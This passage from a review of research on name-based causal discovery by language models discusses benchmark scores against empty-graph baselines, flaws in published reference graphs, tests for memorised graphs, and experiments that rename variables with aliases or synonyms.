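A proposed graph beats the empty graph's score of 1 only if more than half of its edges are correct (TP > FP).

On small graphs, about 70% of the edges GPT-4o proposed with a whole-graph prompt were correct, well above this threshold. When prompted with pairs of variables, it found more of the true edges (82%), but only about 36% of the edges it proposed were correct. With triplets, it found 90% of the true edges, and about 31% of the edges it proposed were correct.

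Babakov and colleagues suggest that a narrow question leads the model to "overthink" the link between the few variables it is shown. At least part of the effect probably has a simpler cause: even a perfect expert shown only two variables at a time can mistake an indirect effect for a direct one. GPT-4o's high recall fits this account. It identified most of the causal relationships but had no way to tell which ones were direct in the reference graph.

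Across all 35 graphs, GPT-4o with whole-graph prompting found 32% of the true edges and added 0.33 false edges for each true one. These roughly cancel, giving an SHD of 1.0. Turning GPT-4o's answer into the reference graph would therefore take as many corrections as starting from an empty graph.

The answers still contained some information. The median graph in the benchmark has 240 ordered pairs of variables and 21 edges, so a random guess would be right about 9% of the time, whereas roughly half of GPT-4o's proposed edges were right. SHD counts a false edge and a missing edge as equally bad, so a proposed graph scores better than an empty one only if more than half its edges are right. An expert correcting a draft may mind false edges less than missing ones, since deleting an obviously wrong edge is probably easier than thinking of a missing one. But a half-wrong graph is a serious problem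 for a program that treats every edge as fact.

The other models did worse with a single whole-graph query. Llama 3.3 scored 0.81 on the small graphs and 1.14 overall, and Llama 3.1 scored 1.68 and 2.21. Simulated experts lowered Llama 3.1's scores to 0.70 and 1.09, perhaps because a majority vote discards edges that only one expert proposes. For the two larger models, Babakov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference over all graphs between the methods they could apply to every graph, so the extra queries and fine-tuning brought no measurable improvement.

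The small-graph scores also somewhat overstate performance, because GPT-4o could reproduce two of the ten graphs largely from memory. Its average SHD with a whole-graph prompt was 0.65 across all ten graphs, but 0.80 without those two.

### Newer models on the same graphs

Babakov and Bugarín-Diz (2026), in *Decomposition Does Not Help*, returned to the benchmark in June 2026 with four newer models. They left out two graphs that at least one model could reproduce perfectly from memory, which leaves 33. This time they divided SHD by the number of variables instead of the number of edges. With whole-graph prompting, the scores were:

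- GLM-5: 1.57
- GPT-5.2: 1.67
- GPT-OSS-120b: 1.68
- GPT-5.4: 1.71

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, and the paper does not give one. One baseline is an empty graph, whose score on this scale is the number of edges per variable. Using the graph sizes in the 2025 paper, that score averages 1.47 over the 33 graphs. All four models did worse. GLM-5 made about 7% more errors than an empty graph and GPT-5.4 about 16% more, so on average their wrong edges outnumbered their right ones.

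GPT-4o did as well as the empty graph in 2025, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the empty graph in 2026. These results don't establish that GPT-5.4 is worse at this task than GPT-4o, because Babakov and Bugarín-Diz did not rerun GPT-4o, and dividing by variables gives more weight to dense graphs than dividing by edges does. The results also don't show a large improvement between the two models.

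For GLM-5, the paper also breaks the scores down by graph size. The table adds the empty graph's score for the same groups.

| Variables | Graphs | GLM-5, whole graph | GLM-5, clusters | Empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 | 7 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| 10–19 | 12 | 1.62 | 2.27 | 1.30 |
| 20–29 | 4 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 30–49 | 5 | 1.96 | 3.47 | 1.70 |
| 50–79 | 3 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 1.47 |
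| 80 or more | 2 | 2.81 | 8.43 | 2.47 |

GLM-5's errors per variable rise with graph size, though not steadily. Part of the rise occurs because the two largest graphs have many more edges per variable than the smallest. GLM-5 beat the empty graph on graphs with up to 9 variables and on those with 20 to 29, but did worse on all the others. The 20–29 group has only four graphs, so GLM-5's good result there may be luck.

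The cluster column shows the experiment the paper is named after. Babakov and Bugarín-Diz hoped to make large graphs manageable by splitting them up. A program converted each variable's description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped variables with similar meanings. The researchers had the model draw a graph for each group and, in further prompts, identify edges between each pair of groups.

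Errors nearly doubled across the four models, with SHD per variable rising from 1.57–1.71 to between 2.74 and 3.52, depending on the model and on which of two programs represented the meanings. The table shows the better of the two. Asking only about groups with similar meanings, to reduce the number of merging prompts, did not help much.

Babakov and Bugarín-Diz blame errors that build up during merging and the mismatch between similar meaning and causal connection. In the cancer network, for example, sorting by meaning would group Pollution with Smoker as exposures and XRay with Dyspnoea as clinical findings, but neither pair is joined by an edge. Splitting also brings back the weakness of pairs and triplets, because the intermediate variable may be in another group.

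### Names without descriptions

In both of these benchmarks, the models received a clear description of every variable. In *CausalBN-Bench*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) included a stricter condition in which the model sees only the names. They tested 19 models, the newest of which was GPT-4 Turbo, on 15 networks from the bnlearn repository. They dropped the largest network, Pathfinder, from the results because the models did so poorly on it.

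In the names-only condition, the average F1 was 0.37 on the cancer network, 0.22 on Child and 0.13 on Hailfinder, a 56-variable network about severe weather. Even the first of these is weak. Answering "yes" to all 20 ordered pairs in the cancer network gives an F1 of 0.33. The models' graphs were far too dense, and SHD suffered accordingly:

| Network | Edges, and so the empty graph's SHD | Average SHD from names alone |
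|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4 | 13 |
| Child | 25 | 222 |
| Hepar II | 123 | 2,846 |

Most of the models behind these averages were small open models that few people would choose for this task today, and some belonged to the BERT family, which predates chatbots. The three OpenAI models did much better. When Zhou and colleagues asked whether one variable causes another, they averaged an F1 of 0.38 and an SHD of 179, compared with 0.24 and 853 for the open models. But the networks have only about 47 edges on average, so even the OpenAI models had a far worse SHD than an empty graph would.

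Zhou and colleagues also report accuracy above 80% for the OpenAI models on most networks. This is weak evidence that the models recovered the graphs, because a graph with no edges is 93% accurate on Child.

In more recent tests, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026, *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*) used five graphs with 5 to 11 variables. The table shows the average F1 over five runs, first from names alone and then from names plus descriptions and other background about the data.

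| Graph | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.80 |
| Milk filtration | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.28 |
| Walking (gait) | 0.18 → 0.26 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.30 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.51 → 0.67 | 0.11 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.09 |
| Cerebral palsy | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.43 |

The extra information helped GPT-4o on every graph, and on milk filtration it raised the model's result from almost no correct edges to a respectable score. It did not help the Qwen models on cerebral palsy. The larger Qwen model usually did worse than the smaller one, so model size does not reliably predict performance within this range.

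Other studies have found similar results. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored about 17% higher on the Asia network when given the richest descriptions than when given names alone. Kumar and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model, given only names, had an F1 of 0.56 on a seven-variable version of Asia and 0.06 on MUNIN, the medical network with code-like names. The model found none of the 39 edges in a network about faults in a coal gasifier.

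Such tests lag well behind the models in use. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, appears to be the newest model with a published score for name-based discovery. Batool and colleagues' paper dates from November 2026, but its main model, GPT-4o, came out in 2024. The newest model in the stress-testing paper, also from November, is GPT-5.2. *CauTion* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, but combined it with data. Kitson and Constantinou deliberately chose cheap models. A current model may score considerably higher than any of these, but nobody seems to have tested one.

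### Is the published graph right?

All of these scores measure agreement with a published graph. If the graph is wrong, a model can lose points for being right.

Kıcıman and colleagues found cases where this seems to have happened. The neuropathic pain graph has an arrow from a compressed nerve root in the lower back to obesity. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the opposite direction, which medical research supports, since obesity is a risk factor for the nerve problem. The Tübingen benchmark lists Hang Seng Bank's share price as a cause of changes in the share price of HSBC, which owns most of Hang Seng. The model answered that HSBC's price affects Hang Seng's. Both directions are plausible, but the benchmark accepts only one, so the model's answer counts as an error.

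Published graphs often come with little justification. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, reviewed 72 causal graphs that researchers had published in studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Those researchers gave no evidence for the edges in 50 of the graphs, and for another 11 they mentioned supporting evidence without citing it. They reported involving experts for only 11 graphs. In 39 cases, they did not follow their own graph when deciding which variables to adjust for.

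Those graphs served a different purpose from most benchmark networks, and a researcher may have had good reasons for a graph without printing them. Kitson and Constantinou, for instance, chose only networks whose structure came from experts or a literature review. But if the best medical journals accept graphs without printed reasons, publication alone is no reason to treat a graph as true.

Even copying a graph can introduce errors. Babakov and colleagues had to read 16 of their 35 structures off diagrams by eye. They list 107 edges for a 36-variable network about urinary infections in children, while Kitson and Constantinou list 109 for what appears to be the same network.

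Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, asked people to judge the graphs. They gave GPT-4 Turbo only the variable names from five published networks, with 9 to 56 variables, and merged its answers to ten prompts for each network. Participants then rated the accuracy of GPT-4's graph, the experts' graph and one that algorithms had learned from data, without being told which was which. They used a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score out of 100.

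| Network | Variables | Experts' graph | GPT-4 Turbo's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football matches | 9 | 69.6 | 70.4 |
| COVID-19 in the UK | 17 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Property investment | 27 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| Childhood diarrhoea | 28 | 60.3 | 64.4 |
| Violent reoffending | 56 | 51.9 | 58.5 |

GPT-4's graph did better than the expert graph in every comparison. Participants also had trouble telling the two apart. On balance, they attributed four of the five expert graphs to a language model and three of the five GPT-4 graphs to a human expert.

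The evidence is thin, though. Only 32 of the roughly 1,500 people invited responded, and many of them skipped the larger networks. Only 13 or 14 rated the graphs about reoffending. Most of the differences are small, and the participants were not necessarily specialists in the graphs' subjects.

Judging graphs by plausibility also favors language models, because people prefer arrows that make immediate sense and a model trained on human writing is good at producing them. The experts' COVID-19 graph had an arrow from deaths to uptake of the second vaccine dose. One participant could not understand it, and another took it for a language model's reasoning error. The experts may have meant that news of deaths persuaded people to get vaccinated. An unexpected arrow like this could be a mistake or the most useful one in the graph, and readers cannot determine which from plausibility ratings.

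The study shows that GPT-4's graphs could differ a good deal from the experts' without looking worse to educated readers. Some of the differences that the benchmarks count as errors are therefore probably reasonable alternatives. It is hard to say how many, because *CausalGraphBench* has no score for a second human expert. GPT-4o's result would be unremarkable if two specialists working separately from the same list of names also had an SHD near 1.0, but poor if theirs was 0.3.

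An error in the reference graph can also inflate a model's score. A model that learned the published graph during training can repeat the error, and the test will count it as correct.

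## Whether the models had already seen the answers

A language model can get an edge right in three ways:

- It recalls the published graph. The cancer network, for example, has been on the bnlearn website for years.
- It recalls sentences that state the link. Thousands of web pages say that smoking causes lung cancer.
- It infers a link that no text states. Suppose a factory's list includes the setting of a valve installed last month and the temperature of the tank it feeds. Nobody has written about this valve, but a model that has learned what valves do could still draw the arrow.

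The edge looks the same in all three cases, but the difference matters for a new list of variables with no published graph. A score that comes from recalling published graphs doesn't predict how well the model will do on that list. A model that recalls a graph also repeats the graph's simplifications, such as the missing arrow from Smoker to Dyspnoea.

Recalling sentences about causal links doesn't invalidate a test, because the model can use the same sentences on a new list of variables. But it does limit what the model is useful for, since only inference can find a link that nobody has written about.

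### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that models get the right answers by recall. They start from a theorem that observational data cannot settle causal questions without some causal assumptions. Training text is observational data, but they argue that it already contains such assumptions because people have written them down.

They illustrate this with the fact that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, presumably because rich countries have more of both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. Other countries have neither. A quarter of all countries therefore have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. From these figures alone, chocolate might seem to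 double a country's chances. Someone who has also read that wealth drives both, and that chocolate has no effect on laureates, can work out that handing out chocolate would leave the figure at a quarter.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. Their main example is that altitude affects temperature. A scientist can learn this from measurements, while a model can learn it from Wikipedia. (Altitude and temperature are also one of the Tübingen pairs, on which GPT-4 did so well in 2023.)

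Proving the conjecture would take three steps: identifying the process that put causal facts into the training text, showing that repeating those facts minimises training error, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two close to infeasible, so they tested only whether models give the right facts, using GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, and later GPT-4. The results were mixed, so they called the models "weak" parrots. On the cancer network, GPT-4's graphs had an average SHD of 7.4 over five wordings of the question, worse than the 4 an empty graph would get. Three of the wordings did not ask for a direction, which probably added errors.

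One of their own results counts against the strictest reading of the conjecture. They gave the models chains of causes with invented names such as Quab and Blaong, then asked what followed. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly, and GPT-3 got none right. No training text could have contained the answers, so GPT-4 must at least have learned a general pattern for combining causal statements. But the prompt stated the individual links, which the model has to supply itself in name-based discovery.

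The best reply to the parrot argument accepts that models may only be recalling. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones. A model that only remembers published facts can still save the scientist time by filling in the familiar part of the graph. Human experts also rely on memory. Zečević and colleagues themselves note that people recall that higher places are colder without consulting temperature records.

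A model that only recalls its training text may be enough for a researcher who wants a summary of the literature, but not for one looking for an unreported side effect of a drug. Even the summary can be wrong, because the model also learns the false statements in that text.

### Counting causal sentences in the training data

Testing the parrot argument properly requires access to the training text, which most companies keep private. Feng, Qu and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, 2025) used OLMo and BLOOM, two models with public training data. Both were small versions with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they were far weaker than the leading models at the time.

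Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They collected 1,900 causal pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and 814 from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims found on the web. They added each pair in reverse as a false example. They also used the links in six causal graphs.
2. They searched the training text for about twenty phrasings of each link, such as "A causes B" and "B is a result of A".
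3. They asked the model ten times whether A causes B and took the majority answer.
4. They grouped the pairs by how often the link appeared in the text and compared accuracy between groups.

The models judged a causal link more accurately the more often it appeared in the training data. Most of the matches also had the direction right. The training data for OLMo contained 41,407 matches for the ConceptNet pairs in the correct direction and 3,410 in reverse. For CauseNet, the counts were 949,427 and 107,070. "Smoking causes lung cancer" alone had 13,652 matches, against 99 for the reverse.

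This correlation doesn't prove that the models were recalling sentences. People write most about obvious causes, which may also be the easiest to infer. Feng and colleagues addressed this by making up causal relations and further training OLMo on text that stated them 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Accuracy again rose with repetition. Nobody could have inferred these relations, so repetition must have caused the improvement. The experiment shows that models learn causal links from repeated sentences, but it doesn't rule out that they can also judge links in other ways.

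Frequency in the training text also leaves much of the models' accuracy unexplained. The average CauseNet pair had about 1,170 matches in OLMo's training text and the average ConceptNet pair about 22, yet OLMo was right about 71% of the time on both. BLOOM scored 50% and 51%, no better than guessing, although its training text contained about 30 matches for the average CauseNet pair. A phrase search also misses most of the ways people express a causal link. It would not count a sentence about smokers dying young of tumours, for example, so a model may have read about a link that has no matches.

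### Wrong statements and missing context

Feng and colleagues also examined how a model's confidence in a true link varies with contradictions in the training text. They measured confidence as the share of the model's ten answers that were "yes", and compared it with the ratio of reversed to correct statements in the text.

OLMo's confidence fell as this ratio rose. The correlation was −0.98 for ConceptNet and −0.71 for CauseNet, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. For BLOOM it was −0.86 on ConceptNet, but on CauseNet two measures of correlation had opposite signs. Each figure compares averages for a few groups of pairs, so it is less precise than it looks. OLMo's −0.98 drops to −0.4 when calculated from the groups' ranks alone.

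The made-up relations again provide a cleaner test. Feng and colleagues stated each one correctly 1,000 times and added as many as 1,000 sentences that reversed or denied it. OLMo's confidence in the correct version fell as the number of contradictions grew. A popular misconception could weaken a model's confidence in a true link, even if the true statement is also common.

Context also changed the models' answers. For instance, soaking in a hot spring causes relaxation, but not if the water is scalding. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o write scenarios that made a causal link more or less likely to hold, and thirteen people checked a set of them. The table shows how often each model then answered "yes" when asked about links in the causal graphs.

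| Model | No scenario | Favourable scenario | Unfavourable scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 65% | 88% | 42% |
| BLOOM 7B | 63% | 76% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65% | 86% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 92% | 27% |

Changing the answer is often correct here, so BLOOM's consistency isn't a strength. But the results show a problem with giving only variable names. If a prompt doesn't describe the population or the circumstances, the answer depends on assumptions about them, which may not match the study.

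### Asking a model to recite a graph

Contamination means that a test's answers were in the text a model was trained on. For models with private training data, researchers look for it indirectly by asking the model to reconstruct the graph. Babakov and colleagues did this for all 35 graphs in their 2025 benchmark:

1. They named the paper that introduced the graph, and the website if there was one, and described the graph's purpose and subject. They did not provide the variable names.
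2. They asked the model to list the variables and explain each one.
3. They had GPT-4o match this list to the real one by meaning.
4. If the model had found more than 85% of the variables, and its list was within 15% of the right length, they asked it for the edges and compared them with the published ones.

The length limit is needed because a model can find variables by guessing if it lists enough of them. Llama 3.1 8B listed 143 variables for a six-variable graph about milk filtration and matched three. GPT-4o listed 17 for a six-variable graph about strokes and matched five.

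The Cancer, Asia and Alarm graphs stood out. GPT-4o listed all five variables and all four edges of Cancer without an error. For Asia, it found every variable but only four of the eight edges. For Alarm, a 37-variable network about monitoring patients, it found 95% of the variables and proposed 46 edges, which is the correct number, but the error count implies that only about 13 of them were right. Llama 3.3 70B did as well as GPT-4o on Cancer and Asia but did not recognise Alarm.

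Memorization made a large difference on the small graphs. With an ordinary whole-graph prompt, GPT-4o averaged an SHD per edge of 0.06 on Cancer and Asia, far better than its average on the other small graphs. On Alarm it scored 1.43, worse than its average of 0.98 on other graphs of similar size. Memorizing a network's variables evidently doesn't help a model much if it hasn't also memorized the edges.

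In 2026, Babakov and Bugarín-Diz repeated the check with newer models and a stricter requirement that the list of variables match exactly. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120b passed only for Cancer, and GLM-5 passed for Cancer and Sachs, a network of signalling proteins. GPT-5.4 passed for five graphs. The table shows GPT-5.4's edge scores converted to error counts, with a reversed edge counted as two errors.

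| Graph | Variables | Edges, and so the empty graph's errors | GPT-5.4's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Coma | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| COVID-19 | 20 | 26 | 4 |
| Sachs | 11 | 17 | 8 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 15 |

Babakov and Bugarín-Diz left two graphs, Cancer and Coma, out of their scores. They kept the other three and took the remaining errors as a sign that the benchmark tests more than memorisation.

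That seems too generous for these three graphs. GPT-5.4 made 0.2 errors per variable on COVID-19 and 0.41 on Alarm, compared with a benchmark average of 1.71 when it had the variable names and descriptions. It may have worked out some edges from the variables it had just listed, but partial recall is a likely explanation for much of the gap. Any recall would have improved GPT-5.4's average, so it can't explain why that average was worse than an empty graph's.

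The exact-match rule may also have missed contamination in the Asia network. The benchmark uses a seven-variable version of the original eight-variable network, so a model that had memorized the original perfectly would list one variable too many and pass as uncontaminated.

GPT-5.4 recognised more graphs than GPT-4o had. In 2025, GPT-4o found only 15% of the COVID-19 variables and two of the five Coma variables. A benchmark of fixed, public graphs can become less useful with each new generation of models.

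### Standard graphs and new ones

Srivastava and colleagues used a different set of reconstruction tests in 2025. They gave the model the name of a dataset and one of three things:

- some of the variables, with a request for the rest
- all of the variables and some of the edges, with a request for the remaining edges
- part of the graph, with a request for the missing variables and edges

They varied the revealed share from 0% to 75%. The table gives F1 scores at 0%, when the model had only the dataset's name in the first test and only the name and the variables in the second.

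| Graph | Listing the variables | Listing the edges, given the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Each of four newer graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores for listing variables are strong evidence of memorization, since nobody could work out Alarm's 37 variables from the word "Alarm". The scores for listing edges are weaker evidence, because the model has the variable names and can reason about them, as in ordinary name-based discovery.

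On the Child network, F1 for listing the variables fell from 1.00 to 0.11 when the prompt revealed a quarter of them. A hint should make recall easier, so either the results vary a lot by chance or the prompts affected the model in some other way.

The four newer graphs in the last row are the other half of the study. Srivastava and colleagues took them from recent research and tested a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021, before their publication:

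- a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 edges, keeping each edge that at least two of five experts supported
- a graph of COVID-19 in the lungs with 11 variables and 20 edges, based on sessions with 7 to 12 experts
- a larger graph of COVID-19 complications with 63 variables and 138 edges
- a graph of bus delays in Sweden with 11 variables, for which experts listed ten edges that should exist and ten that should not

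GPT-4's F1 with breadth-first prompting was 0.56 on Alzheimer's disease, 0.60 on COVID-19 in the lungs, 0.31 on bus delays and 0.05 on COVID-19 complications. The same method had scored 0.93 on Asia.

Some of this drop is probably because the models could not recall the new graphs from training, but the new graphs are also harder. The Alzheimer's graph has more than twice as many edges as Asia, and the experts behind it disagreed substantially. The bus graph is incomplete, since the researchers did not know the true structure. A fairer comparison would match old and new graphs for size, density and subject.

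A new graph can also contain links that were already known. Srivastava and colleagues describe theirs as a mix of established and novel relationships, and GPT-4 had presumably read papers containing the established ones. The same is true of the 67 pairs that Kıcıman and colleagues took from recent books. A recent publication date rules out recall of the published graph or test, but a model can still recall older sentences about the same link. Measuring inference separately would require scoring the novel links alone, and Srivastava and colleagues do not report such a score.

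Newer models may have seen these four graphs in training. Srivastava and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which came out after the graphs they used. GPT-4 Turbo scored about as well as the older GPT-4, doing better on the Alzheimer's disease graph and slightly worse on the graph of COVID-19 in the lungs. Srivastava and colleagues take this to mean that the graphs were too rare in the training data to be memorised, but they still recommend collecting new graphs every year.

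### When a model fails to recite a graph

A model's failure to recite a graph is weak evidence that it has never seen the graph. When Babakov and colleagues named the source of the Asia graph and asked for its edges, GPT-4o produced half of them. When they gave it the variables with descriptions and used an ordinary whole-graph prompt, it made only one error. The variable names may have triggered a memory that the paper's title did not, or GPT-4o may have worked out the remaining edges, and the recitation test can't distinguish these explanations.

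The zeros for the newer graphs raise a similar doubt. When given every variable in the Alzheimer's graph and asked for the edges, the model got none right. Yet with breadth-first prompting, GPT-4 proposed enough correct edges on the same graph to reach an F1 of 0.56. The model may have refused to reproduce an unfamiliar dataset, or answered in a format the scoring program could not read. Whatever the reason, a zero on this test doesn't measure the model's knowledge of the subject.

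Other gaps are harder to check. A model may have seen the graph under another name or in a paper that reused it, and researchers usually try only one or two sources. It may also remember a few distinctive edges, which would raise its score without enabling it to recite the graph convincingly. Srivastava and colleagues accept that low scores on their tests do not conclusively rule out memorisation.

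Training dates give better protection, as long as the company states them accurately and the graph did not circulate earlier as a draft. For contaminated graphs, Babakov and colleagues suggest rewording the variable names so that the model is less likely to recall the graph. They warn that rewording can also change what a variable means. A lower score might then come from a worse description of the variables, even if the model had never memorised the graph.

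## Experiments that change the variable names

If a model gets its causal edges from the variable names, changing the names should change the edges. Researchers have tried four kinds of change, and the table applies each one to Dyspnoea in the cancer network. The last column gives the ideal response, which would come from a model relying only on perfect medical knowledge.

| Change | Example | What it tests | Ideal response |
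|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Shortness of breath | Whether the answer depends on one particular word | The same graph |
| Code or abbreviation | Dysp | Whether the model can work out what the name stands for | The same graph, if the code is decipherable |
| Alias | Heron | How much of the answer comes from the name's meaning | No answer |
| Added description | Dyspnoea: whether the patient is short of breath | Whether the name left something out | The same graph or a better one |

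### Aliases with no meaning

In *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors* (2025), Lyu, Turcan and colleagues renamed variables after animals, colours or atoms, choosing the aliases without regard to the graph. They did this five times with each type of alias on three networks: Asia (lung disease, 8 variables), Insurance (car insurance, 27) and Hepar II (liver disease, 70). Their method, MosaCD, finds links in data and uses a language model to help decide their directions. They compared it with seven other methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows F1 with meaningful names, then with aliases.

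| Method | Asia | Insurance | Hepar II |
|---|---|---|---|
| MosaCD | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.36 |
| Whole-graph prompt | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| Vashishtha and colleagues | 0.93 → 0.54 | 0.77 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.25 |
| Jiralerspong and colleagues | 0.46 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.05 | 0.16 → 0.05 |
| Causal Disco | 0.86 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.92 → 0.25 |
| LLM-CD | 0.94 → 0.62 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.16 |
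| ILS-CSL | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.76 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| SCP | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| SPR (no language model) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

F1 fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. The whole-graph prompt is the closest of these methods to name-based discovery, and it lost almost all of its accuracy when aliases replaced the variable names. Its F1 of 0.22 on Asia equals the average score from putting the eight variables in a random order and drawing an arrow from each one to all the later ones.

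MosaCD's score fell less because it still had the data. With aliases, it scored within 0.01 of SPR, which is the same method without the language model, so it lost only what GPT-4o-mini had contributed. Vashishtha and colleagues' method scored below SPR on all three networks, probably because it used the directions that GPT-4o-mini kept supplying for variables renamed as animals and colours.

The smaller changes in the table mean little. ILS-CSL lost 0.05 on Asia, for instance, but its score with meaningful names differed by much more between this experiment (0.67) and the paper's main comparison (0.93). MosaCD's losses are larger, and a separate test supports them. Lyu and colleagues varied how many variables had uninformative names and descriptions. With 40% uninformative, MosaCD's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.81 on Asia and from 0.72 to 0.60 on Hepar II. With all of them uninformative, it fell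 to 0.67 on Asia and 0.42 on Hepar II.

These results show that the methods depended on what the names mean, but not why the meaning helped. A model that had memorised the Asia graph but had no medical knowledge would do well with the original names, and so would a model with medical knowledge that had never been trained on the graph. Renaming tuberculosis "heron" would remove the first model's cue for recalling the graph and the second model's means of identifying the disease. Both scores would fall in the same way, so the alias experiment can't separate causal knowledge from contamination. Lyu and colleagues do not attribute the fall they observed to memorisation.

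A graph published after the model's release is better evidence on that question. Lyu and colleagues built a 211-variable task about river flow from a dataset published in 2026, well after GPT-4o-mini came out. MosaCD scored 0.40 on it and SPR scored 0.25. GPT-4o-mini could not have memorised this graph, so its general knowledge probably explains MosaCD's higher score.

### Anonymous names with descriptions

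An alias removes a variable's meaning only if nothing else in the prompt supplies it. For *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (November 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the direction of edges in five networks (Asia, Sachs, Child, Insurance and Alarm). They sent 1,280 requests about true edges under each of four conditions. The model could also answer "unknown", so the last column counts only the answers that gave a direction.

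| Condition | Correct, all requests | Correct, when it gave a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 89% | 93% |
| Benchmark's identity removed | 87% | 90% |
| Variable names made anonymous | 82% | 87% |
| Descriptions shuffled among variables | 55% | 73% |

Making the names anonymous lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points, presumably because the model could still identify the variables from their descriptions. Attaching the descriptions to the wrong variables lowered it by 34 points. On three other networks (Barley, Hailfinder and Win95pts), accuracy was 80% with the original input, 64% with anonymous names and 37% with shuffled descriptions.

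With shuffled descriptions, Claude still gave a direction in three-quarters of the requests about the first five networks, and 73% of those answers were right. Random guessing would get 50%, so some cue must have survived the shuffling. Claude may have recognised the networks, or the order of the variables may have helped, and Mohsin and colleagues do not rule out either explanation. On the other three networks, 55% of the directions Claude gave were right.

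In all of these experiments, a fall in accuracy does not indicate a flaw in the model, because the names and descriptions were its evidence. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested a task in which the names should not matter. Each question in CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no causal questions, states the causal relationships and probabilities needed for the answer. Yu and Zhou replaced names such as "smoking" with X1 and X2 and changed nothing else. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 62% to 54%. Nine larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, lost an average of 6.7 percentage points. For the small models, the loss almost vanished on questions that originally used made-up words.

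The small models did only a little better than guessing to begin with, so their results are weak evidence about stronger models. Still, familiar names affected the answers even when the prompt contained everything the models needed. A user who describes an unusual setting, such as a hospital where only smokers get X-rays, can't assume that the model will follow the description over its associations with the names.

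### Disguised names

Synonyms could in principle separate knowledge from memory better than aliases, because they keep the meaning but remove the exact words used in the published graph. Kitson and Constantinou tried synonyms on their 26 networks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 each network's full definition and original paper, and had it write new names and descriptions. In the Asia network, "asia" became "endemic_travel", and tuberculosis became "mycobacterial_infection".

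In a paper from August 2026, they audited these disguises. They showed the disguised variables to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it to rate how identifiable each benchmark was, from 0 (not identifiable) to 10 (identifiable with high confidence). It also rated the original names for comparison.

| Network | Original names | Disguised names | Disguised names with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
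| Alarm | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Asia | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Sachs | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Barley | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Mildew | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of all 26 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

The disguises worked well for some obscure networks and poorly for famous ones. For the best-known benchmarks, Claude could match the disguised names to the originals. It recognised Alarm partly from the number of variables, 37, and from groups of them about ventilation and heart rate, which no choice of synonyms would hide. Barley became easier to identify, probably because its original names are abbreviations and the disguised ones are readable. On average, adding descriptions cancelled the benefit of the disguise.

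The auditor also rated how much of the causal structure the names revealed. In a network about vaccine risks, one disguised name was "vaccine-induced coagulopathy", which includes its own cause. In a network about fishing vessels, "unstable cargo loading" pointed to "stability loss". Words such as "outcome" and "score" suggested variables at the end of the graph, and "baseline" and "input" suggested ones at the start. The original names often revealed just as much. But in one network about risks to shipping, the rating rose from 4 out of 10 with the original names to 7 with the disguised ones.

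These ratings are rough. Claude rated the Child network's disguised names as revealing more on their own (6) than with descriptions added (4), although the prompt with descriptions also contained everything in the other prompt.

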